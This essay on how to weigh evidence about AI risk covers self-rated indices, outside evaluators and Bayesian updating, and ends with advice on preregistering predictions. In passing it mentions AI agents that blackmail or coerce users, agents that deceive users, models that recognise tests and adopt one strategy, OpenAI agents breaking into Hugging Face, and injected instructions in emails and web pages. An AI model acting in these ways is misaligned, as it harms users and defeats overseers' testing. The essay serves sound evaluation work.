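Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This result may impress investors and alarm other people, so it is difficult to know whether a high or a low figure would serve the company's interests. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

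A rating model could inflate the figure with fairly ordinary mistakes. If Claude really led 18% of the work, and the rater wrongly gave the same label to 10% of the rest, the index would be 26%. February's low figure is some evidence against this, because the same error rate would have raised it to around 10%. This comparison works only if Anthropic used the same rater and the same rules in both months. A sample rated by human researchers who hadn't seen the rating model's labels would be more convincing.

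As with the index, a model grades its own work in Anthropic's results for ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark OpenAI was running when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic reports how many of a model's attacks exploited the intended weakness, and the same model that carried out the attacks judges which ones did. An automatic check first confirms that the attack reached a hidden password, so the model can't invent a success, but the model still decides whether the success counts.

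### What a company may reasonably withhold

Some secrecy makes the public safer. A full account of where a model fails in weapons research, and which prompts brought out its best work, could help an attacker. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test useless. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says it withholds information to prevent misuse and to protect trade secrets, such as details of training and computing power. Its February 2026 Risk Report lists an appendix that the company removed entirely.

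Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold information, because the same information may be needed to judge a risk. A person familiar with earlier disputes told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Readers can't tell whether a redacted page contains a recipe, a business plan or an embarrassing result.

One solution is to show the page to an outsider who is allowed to say publicly whether the cut was justified. Anthropic compares this to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners.

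### Who can look inside in late 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI soon agreed that the evaluators should have editorial independence. But Reuters' sources said that in negotiations as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over whole reports.

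Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. The table also includes a review METR carried out under an earlier arrangement.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, with six staff at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Its findings without a veto, subject to narrow redactions that it can criticise publicly |
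| Evaluators at the middle level | More than those at the first level | Its findings without approval, subject to redactions it can challenge |
| SecureBio, at the first level | Material for a narrow review of the August weapons chapter | Only what Anthropic approves |
| METR, reviewing the August chapter on misalignment | The internal version of the Risk Report and nothing else | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |

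In that last review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state plainly that they did not have employee-level access. Readers might assume they did, because METR published the review on 20 October, five days after the announcement. They call their review relatively lightweight, and report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A short statement like this, on what the reviewers saw and who could stop them, is worth looking for before reading any outside review.

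Outside evaluators also differ in their financial independence from the developer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, METR takes no funding from AI companies and depends on donors and public bodies. Anthropic's other evaluators include Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards together. This partnership is in tension with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators not depend on it financially. As of the October article, OpenAI had not yet presented a plan for embedded evaluators.

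Government institutes can get access that ordinary customers can't. For its hacking tests in the summer of 2026, Britain's AISI ran models with the developers' filters switched off. AISI and its US counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, also helped Gray Swan build a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in emails and web pages. Anthropic reports that, on this benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 5.5 within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time. A benchmark designed by outsiders makes it harder for a company to choose a flattering test, but it still matters who ran it.

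Outside review in the United States is still mostly voluntary. On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". California's law on advanced models, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to hire any. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can use this power to check compliance or investigate a serious risk, but it doesn't have to examine every model before release.

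## How much should one finding change a belief?

After tracing a claim to see what its evidence supports, the reader has to decide how much that evidence should change a belief they already hold. A finding supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and news reports rarely include that comparison. If almost any model would blackmail somebody in a particular test scenario, an agent doing so there is weak evidence about its behavior in ordinary use.

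### One test and one audit

Bayes' rule turns the comparison into arithmetic. Its simplest form uses odds, here the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds given to a claim before the finding, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 strengthens belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 weakens it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

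All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose some people think AI agents coerce their users, for example by threatening to reveal a secret, in one session out of 10,000, and others think the rate is one in 100,000. A reader gives the higher rate a probability of 20% and the lower rate 80%, so the prior odds on the higher rate are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

Researchers then stage a test, and the model coerces a fictional user. The reader thinks this had a 90% chance of happening if the higher rate is right, and a 60% chance if the lower one is, because the scene pushes the model so hard. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the posterior odds are 0.25 × 1.5, or 0.375. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.375/1.375, or about 27%, which is only seven percentage points higher than before the test.

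Next, auditors read the logs of 30,000 real sessions and find no coercion. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the chance of finding none is 0.9999 raised to the power 30,000, or about 0.05. If the rate is one in 100,000, the chance is about 0.74. The ratio of the first chance to the second is about 0.07, so the reader's belief falls from 27% to about 2.5%.

A reader who saw the audit first and the test second would also end at 2.5%, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the result. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) treats this kind of updating as the standard for a perfectly rational person, and adds that real people often use mental shortcuts instead. The starting point does affect the result. Someone who starts at exactly 0% will stay there whatever the evidence, because zero odds times any ratio is zero.

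The steep fall after the audit depends on assuming that only these two rates are possible, that the sessions are independent and typical of all sessions, and that the auditors would notice every case. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because a user who gave in to a threat and deleted the conversation would leave nothing to find. If the auditors caught only half of the cases, the ratio would be about 0.26 and the belief would fall to 9%. If they caught one case in ten, it would fall only to 22%.

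### What a clean record rules out

The audit can also be useful to someone who doesn't want to choose a prior. According to the rule of three, if an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. The bound is the rate p at which n clean trials in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, p comes out close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 30,000 clean sessions the bound is one in 10,000, the very rate that the worried side proposed. (The Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper end, about 3.8/n, because it leaves 2.5% beyond that end instead of 5%.)

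Doctors have long used this rule for the side effects of drugs. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, recommend it for samples of more than 30. If none of 300 patients has a certain side effect, it might still affect as many as one patient in 100. They also want readers to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked, because studies that search actively, for instance with a checklist, find far more side effects than studies that wait for patients to complain. When a study doesn't mention side effects, they consider it safest to assume that nobody checked for them or wrote them down. When a developer says it saw no worrying behaviour, readers can likewise ask how many sessions it examined and how it searched them.

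The bound is a worst case, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. An audit that found no coercion in 30 sessions would give an upper bound of 10%, but it would be misleading to report that agents may coerce a tenth of their users.

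*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), from the research lab of the security company APIsec, applies the same mathematics to tests in which people try to make a model produce something harmful. One of its examples is AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts. That is enough to distinguish a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time from one that does so half as often, since 458 harmless answers in a row would shift the odds tenfold toward the lower rate. But if the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 harmless answers have a likelihood ratio of 0.77 for the higher rate. A reader who gave the higher rate a 20% chance would move only to 16%.

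Tests for the rarest harms would have to be impractically large. Kaur calculates that if the rate being tested is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 harmless answers can't halve the odds in favour of that rate over a rate half as high. For such harms, developers would need other kinds of evidence rather than a larger version of the same test.

Kaur also defends safety tests against people who think a clean result is nearly worthless, and points out that with 520 prompts and a suspected rate of 1%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. At that rate a tester would expect about five harmful answers, so finding only one also suggests that the rate is below 1%.

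A better way to get strong evidence is to design a test on which safe and unsafe models would perform differently. Suppose an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails on the model being tested, the odds that the model is unsafe drop to a ninth of what they were. If the attack works on 90% of both, the result isn't evidence either way. Readers can't tell from a published success rate which kind of attack the testers used, so Kaur considers the rate a poor measure of how informative a test is.

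### Both results have to count

Suppose the reader from the invented example hasn't seen the result of the staged test yet. Under the reader's assumptions, the chance that the model coerces someone is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 66%. If it does, the reader's belief in the higher rate rises to about 27%. If it doesn't, which has a 34% chance, the belief falls to about 6%. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by the chance of each result, is 20%, the same as the reader's starting belief.

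This holds for any test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, states the principle in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*: "for every expectation of evidence, there is an equal and opposite expectation of counterevidence." It follows from splitting the probability of a hypothesis H according to whether some evidence E turns up:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

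The left side is today's belief, and the right side is the average of tomorrow's possible beliefs. According to LessWrong's entry on *conservation of expected evidence*, this equation is more commonly called the law of total expectation.

Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. They took both a bad life and a good life as proof of a woman's guilt, since witches try to seem virtuous. They also took both fear and calm in prison as proof. Someone who saw only one accusation would have seen half of this reasoning and might have found it convincing.

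People can reason about AI tests in the same way. A worried reader may treat misbehaviour in a test as a sign of danger and good behaviour as a sign that the model recognised the test. A relaxed reader may treat good behaviour as a sign of safety and blame misbehaviour on a contrived scene. If one result raises a reader's belief, the other has to lower it, though one can be strong evidence and the other weak if the strong one was unlikely. The worried reader could do better by separating the well-behaved runs in which the model mentioned a test from those in which it didn't. The first group might justify more worry, but then the remaining results together would have to justify less.

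The direction of a change can still be predictable. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. They will probably become more worried, because they have an 80% chance of moving up to 50%, but the 20% chance of a larger drop to 10% balances this.

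Carlsmith thinks many people, including himself, have got this wrong by leaving out evidence they already expect to see. They say 10% today, although they expect AI to improve a great deal and would say 50% if they met the improved version.

He uses the same principle to show that nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their probability for something will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. If someone at 20% saw a 60% chance of rising to 40%, their average future probability would be at least 24%, so they should already be above 20%. The same limit means that someone who is 99.99% sure of a catastrophe should see less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

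Carlsmith's own estimate failed this check. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. He had also put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%, so his 5% implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems arrived. When he imagined facing them, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant. He allows that new evidence might partly justify the change, but he thinks he may simply have been wrong at the start. He advises saying "oops" and moving to the better number rather than staying near the old one to look consistent.

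### How people miscount the evidence

If ten newspapers report the staged test, their articles should count as one finding. Once the first article is out, the other nine are about as likely to appear whether the claim is true or false, so each has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A reader who treated each article as a new finding would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, taking the belief from 20% to about 94% instead of 27%. Retellings of the TaskRabbit story should also count as one finding.

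Separate studies can also overlap, for instance by using the same scenario or data. The second study then still adds evidence, but less than an independent one would. Kaur describes an extreme case, in which a model works out that it is in a test and adopts one strategy for all its answers. A thousand harmless answers may then provide little more evidence than one, because they all follow from the same strategy.

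Unpublished results can distort a reader's belief even more. Suppose the researchers also ran a second, independent version of the staged test, in which the model behaved well, and published only the first. A well-behaved result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The two results together should lower the reader's belief from 20% to about 9%, but a reader who knows only the published one will raise it to 27%. If the researchers tried five versions and would have published any in which the model misbehaved, learning that it misbehaved in one should barely change the reader's belief, because at least one such result was about 99% likely even under the lower rate.

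Companies can leave out bad results in the same way. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recalls that in February 2023 users found that Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat, sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them. The paper also quotes legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible danger may help the other side in a lawsuit. A company whose staff follow that advice will have fewer records of danger, however dangerous its product is.

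The last mistake is to conclude that there are no cases when nobody has looked for them. *Missing data as data* uses the example of a city where residents are asked about burglaries and nobody reports one. If 99% of the residents answered, burglary is probably rare, but if only 10% did, there may be many burglaries. If no one has audited the agents' sessions, "no known cases" is about equally likely under both rates in the invented example, so the belief should hardly change. If a careful audit of 30,000 sessions found no cases, the belief should fall to a small fraction of what it was.

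### Can guesses be useful?

The reader made up the 60% chance that the staged test would succeed under the lower rate, so the 27% is partly made up too. This objection is stronger for events that have never happened. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, who argue that estimating the risk from artificial general intelligence is "not meaningful" because there are no past data to check the estimates against.

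Carlsmith accepts part of this. He imagines someone asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, then change it to one in 10⁴⁰. The second estimate is ten billion times the first, without any new evidence, which shows that such extreme numbers don't describe real beliefs. But he doesn't think debates about AI catastrophe are like this, and he thinks rough probabilities are worth arguing over.

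Rough numbers can at least show where two people disagree. Suppose two readers start at 20%. One thinks the staged test is fairly informative, with a 90% chance of success under the higher rate and 30% under the lower. The other thinks the test would succeed on almost any model, and puts the chances at 90% and 85%. The table gives their beliefs after the successful test and the clean audit, depending on how many cases the auditors would catch.

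| Share of cases the auditors would catch | Reader who trusts the test | Reader who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 2% |
| Half | 16% | 6% |
| One in ten | 36% | 17% |

Both readers would learn more from checking the auditors than from arguing about the staged test, because that argument hardly matters if the auditors catch everything. Somebody could add invented cases of coercion to the logs and count how many the auditors notice, which would replace one of the guesses with a measurement.

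The table also shows that quoting 2.5% as the answer would be misleading. Someone unsure about both the test and the audit should state their belief as a range from 2% to 36%. That range is wide, but it is still inconsistent with the claim that the staged test has made the higher rate nearly certain.

### Evidence for acting

Whether a belief justifies a precaution also depends on what the precaution costs and how much loss it would prevent. One simple rule is to take the precaution if its cost is less than that loss multiplied by the probability of the harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that coercion at the higher rate would do $100 million of damage, and that either of two precautions would prevent it. Keeping better records costs $1 million, so it is worthwhile if the higher rate is more than 1% likely, while a ban on the agents costs $50 million and is worthwhile only if that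 probability is above 50%. By this rule, someone who thinks the higher rate is 2.5% likely should support better records and oppose the ban.

The drawbacks of restrictive laws are a good reason to want strong evidence before passing them. Seventeen researchers, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks behind them. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to first understand what risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, he also called for an approach based on evidence and science.

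Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is essential, but they object to demanding so much of it that governments can't act on risks that are new or hard to measure. They mention the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. Engineers neglected warnings partly because of that good record. But nine safe flights were weak evidence of safety, since a shuttle with a 28% chance of disaster on each flight would still have a 5% chance of completing nine in a row.

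Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company can sell. Process regulation governs how developers do it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces the missing evidence. Their 15 aims include registering advanced models, reporting incidents, assessing risks and protecting whistleblowers.

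This position is closer to the 17 researchers' position than the argument between them suggests, since requiring an incident report is not a highly committal policy. The proposal's estimate of the downsides is weaker. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible" compared with the risks of AI, but they don't measure it, and even if each of the 15 requirements is light, together they could be a heavy burden on a small company. They reply that the largest developers have already promised to take some of the most demanding steps.

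Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. They add that five of the 17 researchers had links to companies that the article didn't disclose. Undisclosed links are a good reason to check an argument more carefully. The comparison with tobacco is weaker evidence, because an industry facing regulation would probably ask for more proof whether or not its product was dangerous. Casper and colleagues also chose examples where the danger turned out to be real. To estimate how often such requests for delay are wrong, a reader would also need cases where the feared harm never came.

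The tobacco example does show why it matters who controls the evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a concern in earlier research that companies can gain control over regulators' decisions by supplying large amounts of complex information. AI companies also control much of the data and computing power that independent researchers need. If those companies can decide which studies take place, better evidence may take a long time to arrive.

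Governments can use other evidence in the meantime. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) includes modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and historical experience in evidence-based policy, alongside observed harms. A staged test with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 can therefore contribute to a decision, but only with a small weight.

Some opponents of reporting rules fear that the rules will lead to harsher laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. The conservation of expected evidence partly supports their answer, because someone who weighs reports properly can't expect them, on average, to make AI look more dangerous than it does now. But this is true only if the law makes companies count uneventful sessions as well as incidents.

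## How do you state in advance what would change your mind?

People rarely decide in advance what a finding would mean for their views, and afterwards they can usually explain why it fits them. If users report more deception by AI agents, for example, a worried reader can conclude that agents are getting worse, while a relaxed reader can conclude that more people are using them. The conservation of expected evidence rules out counting every possible result as support for the same view, and writing down beforehand what each result would mean makes this mistake much harder to make.

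### Theories that fit everything

In the lecture *Science*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1962) recalls meeting the problem in Vienna in 1919. The psychologist Alfred Adler explained much of human behaviour by feelings of inferiority, and Popper told him about a child whose case didn't seem to fit this theory. Adler explained the case easily, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper suspected that Adler would now count this case as support for the theory, and that he had interpreted and counted his earlier cases the same way.

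Popper also imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save it. On Adler's theory, both men needed to prove that they were daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting a rescue. Because the theory explains both acts equally well, neither act supports it.

Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that the sun bends starlight, so stars seen near the sun during an eclipse should appear slightly out of place. If astronomers had found no such shift when they photographed the eclipse of 1919, they would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain events, and that a confirmation counts only if the prediction was risky. He added in a footnote that people have to agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory.

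Another of his footnotes shows why a prediction needs a number. About half of the shift that Einstein predicted also follows from the older physics, if light consists of particles with weight. Predicting only that the stars would move a little would therefore have been much less risky than predicting how far. The prediction "AI agents will sometimes deceive their users" is hardly risky either, because one case in a billion sessions would make it true.

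Popper thought untestable ideas could still have value. He expected some of Freud's and Adler's ideas to become part of a testable psychology one day, and he thought nearly all scientific theories had begun as myths. A fear or hope about AI that nobody can test yet may still be correct, but the people who hold it can't claim that the evidence supports it.

Popper's standard is too strict for many claims about AI, because a single finding seldom refutes a claim about rates. Even if agents deceive users more often than they used to, an audit might by chance find fewer cases. Asking people to name the findings that would lower their confidence, and to say by how much, is more practical.

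### Who or what to blame for a failed prediction

A failed prediction doesn't show which belief was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces this objection to the French physicist Pierre Duhem. A hypothesis predicts something only in combination with other assumptions, for example about how the instruments work, so one of those may be wrong instead. When Foucault's experiment showed that light travels faster in air than in water, many physicists thought he had refuted the theory that light consists of particles. Duhem replied that the experiment showed only that either the particle theory or another assumption behind the prediction was wrong.

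The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge. Someone determined to believe that there are brick houses on Elm Street can keep believing it whatever they see there. They can decide that they are on the wrong street, that brick looks different from what they thought, or even that they are hallucinating.

Blaming a side assumption is sometimes the right thing to do. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that there was an eighth planet. They calculated where it should be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and Einstein later explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. In both cases, proposing a planet gave astronomers a new prediction that they could check with a telescope.

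The practical reply to Duhem and Quine is to list the side assumptions before the result and say how to check each one. Suppose someone predicts that a new agent will deceive its testers in fewer than 1% of runs, and the rate turns out to be 5%. They may want to blame the AI model that graded the runs. If they had listed the grader's accuracy as an assumption and arranged for two people to reread 100 of the flagged runs, those people's findings would decide whether the excuse held. No list can be complete, as Quine's example shows, but people can treat an unlisted excuse as a new claim that needs its own test, and lower their confidence in the original claim until that test is done.

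### What preregistration has changed

Scientists have a formal version of the advance statement, called preregistration. Before they collect or look at the data, researchers publish their hypotheses, method and analysis plan. This is meant to prevent p-hacking, which is trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, and HARKing, which is short for "hypothesizing after the results are known".

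If the practices are common and preregistration prevents them, preregistered studies should support their hypotheses less often than studies that weren't preregistered. Several teams have compared the two.

| Comparison | Positive results without preregistration | Positive results with it |
|---|---|---|
| Large US trials of heart treatments | 57% | 8% |
| Parapsychology | 46.6% | 16% |
| Three earlier comparisons in psychology | 66% to 96% | 44% to 64% |
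| 193 matched pairs of psychology studies | 68% | 69% |

The heart trials come from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which covers trials funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a benefit on their main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 on had registered their main outcome in advance, and only two showed a benefit on it. But 12 of the 25 found a benefit on some other measure of heart disease. If their researchers had been free to call one of those measures the main outcome, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, which is close to the old rate. Other things also changed around 2000, and there may have been fewer effective new drugs to test.

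In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) compared preregistered studies of alleged psychic abilities with studies that weren't preregistered. This field is a useful test case because, if such abilities don't exist, sound studies that use the usual threshold for statistical significance should find them only about 5% of the time. Researchers reported support for nearly half of their hypotheses without preregistration and for 16% with it, which is still well above 5%. Wiseman and Watt point out that preregistration doesn't correct faults in the experiments, such as participants picking up clues through their ordinary senses. They also note that 13 of the 53 registered confirmatory studies had been discontinued or had not yet returned results.

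The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023), which paired each preregistered psychology study with a similar one from the same year. Three of its own five preregistered predictions failed, since preregistered studies did not have fewer positive results, significantly smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. As the other two predicted, preregistered studies more often included an advance calculation of how many participants were needed, and they had larger samples, with a median of 216 people against 116.

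Studies weren't randomly assigned to be preregistered in any of these comparisons, so careful researchers may simply preregister more often. The results may also be mixed because some registrations demanded more than others. The parapsychology registry belongs to a unit at Edinburgh University, whose staff review each plan for a confirmatory study and have asked for changes to almost every one. Researchers can't alter or withdraw a plan once testing has begun. Most psychology registries leave the checking to the researchers.

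Evidence from economics supports this explanation. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test results from randomised trials and found that registrations often lack the detail needed to constrain researchers. They also found that registration alone made no meaningful difference to the pattern of results, but studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking.

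Even a detailed plan does little if nobody compares it with the published study. Wiseman and Watt cite evidence that about a third of preregistered medical trials publish a different main outcome from the one they registered. According to its full title, *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that trials whose main outcome changed were also more likely to report a statistically significant one. A private reader can guard against the same problem by showing their statement of what would change their mind to someone who disagrees with it, and by keeping it where they can't quietly edit it.

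Preregistration leaves room for surprises, though some researchers fear it doesn't. Researchers can still explore their data as long as they label what they find as exploratory, and they can depart from the plan if they say so. For example, Van den Akker and colleagues decided late to leave some hypotheses out of their main comparison. They explained why, and also gave the result under the original plan, which was almost identical. In a stricter form of preregistration, the registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the results exist. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a comparison in which 353 researchers rated such reports as more rigorous than standard papers and no less novel.

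Preregistration is still rare in AI research. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that publication venues in the field don't require it, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls it "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". However, the researchers who ran the 2025 trial of novices in a biology laboratory did register their main outcome beforehand. AI research may need preregistration more than psychology does, because rerunning an experiment on an AI model costs almost nothing. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that researchers can vary the prompt, the model, the temperature (a setting for how random the output is) and the method of extracting an answer from the text. Ten prompts, four models, three temperatures and two extraction methods give 240 combinations. If there were no real effect, about 12 of them would still be significant at the 5% level.

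*Safety Under Scaffolding*, which tested how the software around a model affects safety, found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it. A reader who wants to treat the next test of a model as decisive should therefore state which score will count before seeing any results.

### Finding the question that matters

An advance statement also has to be about a crux, which is an open question whose answer would change your view of a larger claim. If your view of AI's danger doesn't depend on test scores, you could predict next year's scores perfectly and learn nothing about whether AI is dangerous. The post *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!* defines cruxes for the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. A proposition is a crux if you think it has a 5% to 95% chance of being true, and if your probability of catastrophe would be at least five percentage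 points higher or lower if it were true than if it were false.

In a double crux, two people who disagree look for a question whose answer could change either person's mind. Sabien describes the method in *Double Crux*, written for the handbook of CFAR, an organisation that teaches reasoning techniques. The pair start by stating their disagreement concretely. Each then lists the beliefs that support their own view, and they compare lists to find a belief they also disagree about and that both of their views depend on. They test it by imagining that they have learned the answer and asking whether they would really change their minds. If not, they look for another.

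Sabien's example is an argument about school dress codes. Facts about whether schools should have them are hard to gather, but two people might agree that schools should require uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and shouldn't if they don't. That agreement counts as success, even though they still disagree about uniforms, because researchers can study whether uniforms prevent bullying.

The same method works for AI. Suppose Ana wants a person to approve every email that her company's AI agent sends, while Ben thinks this wastes time because staff click "yes" without reading. They might find that both would change their minds depending on how many misleading emails the staff catch, so they could put 50 in the queue and count how many the staff stop. Ben would accept the approvals if the staff stopped 45, and Ana would look for another safeguard if they stopped five.

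Sabien admits that double crux "has yet to receive formal study". A commenter on the original *Double Crux* post doubts that the crux itself achieves much, and suspects that the method works because it gives people something to do other than try to win. Another reader, who took part in a double crux discussion, compares it to people with no medical training judging whether a surgeon is cutting correctly. In this reader's view, the participants should have studied the subject instead of searching their own beliefs for a testable question. For claims about AI, this is a good reason to read the primary source before looking for a crux, since its methods section may already answer the question or suggest a better one.

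### The written statement

A usable statement should give the claim, the writer's current confidence in it, and the findings that would raise or lower that confidence and by how much. It should also list the source and date that will settle the matter, what will not count as evidence, and the side assumptions. The table gives an invented example.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | AI agents deceived their users more often per session in the second half of 2026 than a year earlier. An agent deceives a user if it tells them something that its own record of its actions contradicts. |
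| Present confidence | 60% |
| Finding that would raise it | A comparable measurement shows a rise: move to 80% |
| Finding that would lower it | A comparable measurement, large enough to detect a rise, shows none: move to 30% |
| Source and date | An outside audit of randomly chosen sessions from both periods, published by 30 June 2027 |
| What will not count | More user posts about deceptive agents |
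| Side assumptions | The logs are complete, the mix of tasks is similar, and the auditors notice deception equally well in both periods |

The confidence has to be a number because people can agree on a phrase while meaning different probabilities by it. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, a CIA official in the 1950s, whose analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report. When he asked what they meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The claim also needs dates, because people may have different periods in mind. One commenter on the list of cruxes suspects that many people give a low probability of catastrophe because they are thinking only about the first few years of advanced AI.

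The words "large enough to detect a rise" prevent a small audit from counting as reassurance. Suppose agents deceived users in one session per 1,000 a year ago, and the rate has since risen by half. Auditors would need about 80,000 sessions from each period to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant rise. With 10,000 from each, the chance would be about 17%. If no adequate audit appears by June 2027, the writer should stay at 60% and record that the question is still open.

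More user posts don't count as a reason to change your mind, because the writer expects them whether or not the claim is true. The study of "scheming" reports on X showed how quickly such posts can multiply while people are also giving more work to agents. Strictly speaking, a large increase in posts might justify a small change, but a fixed rule stops the writer from adjusting their estimate by a few points after every alarming screenshot.

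#### Checking that the numbers fit together

The writer's three probabilities imply a fourth. If q is the chance that an adequate audit finds a rise, today's 60% has to be the average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by their chances:

60 = 80q + 30(1 − q)

This gives 50q = 30, so q is 0.6. The numbers are consistent only if the writer thinks a measured rise is 60% likely. It is a coincidence that this equals their confidence in the claim, since q is about what auditors will find and the claim is about what agents did. A writer who thinks a measured rise is 80% likely should already be 70% confident in the claim (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70), unless one of the other numbers is wrong.

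The statement also implies how much the writer trusts the audit. The chance that the claim is true and the audit finds a rise is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. Dividing by the 60% chance that the claim is true gives an 80% chance that the audit would detect a real rise. The chance that it would report a rise when there was none is (0.6 × 0.2)/0.4, or 30%. Random variation alone would rarely produce a false rise, so the writer must seriously doubt a side assumption, perhaps because auditors are getting better at noticing deception. If the auditors mixed the sessions and hid the dates, and the writer lowered the 30% to 10%, a measured rise should raise the writer's confidence in the claim to 92% instead of 80%.

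#### Measuring what the audit is worth

The expected shift is the average distance that a finding will move a belief, whichever way it goes. Here the writer has a 60% chance of moving up 20 points and a 40% chance of moving down 30:

0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24 points

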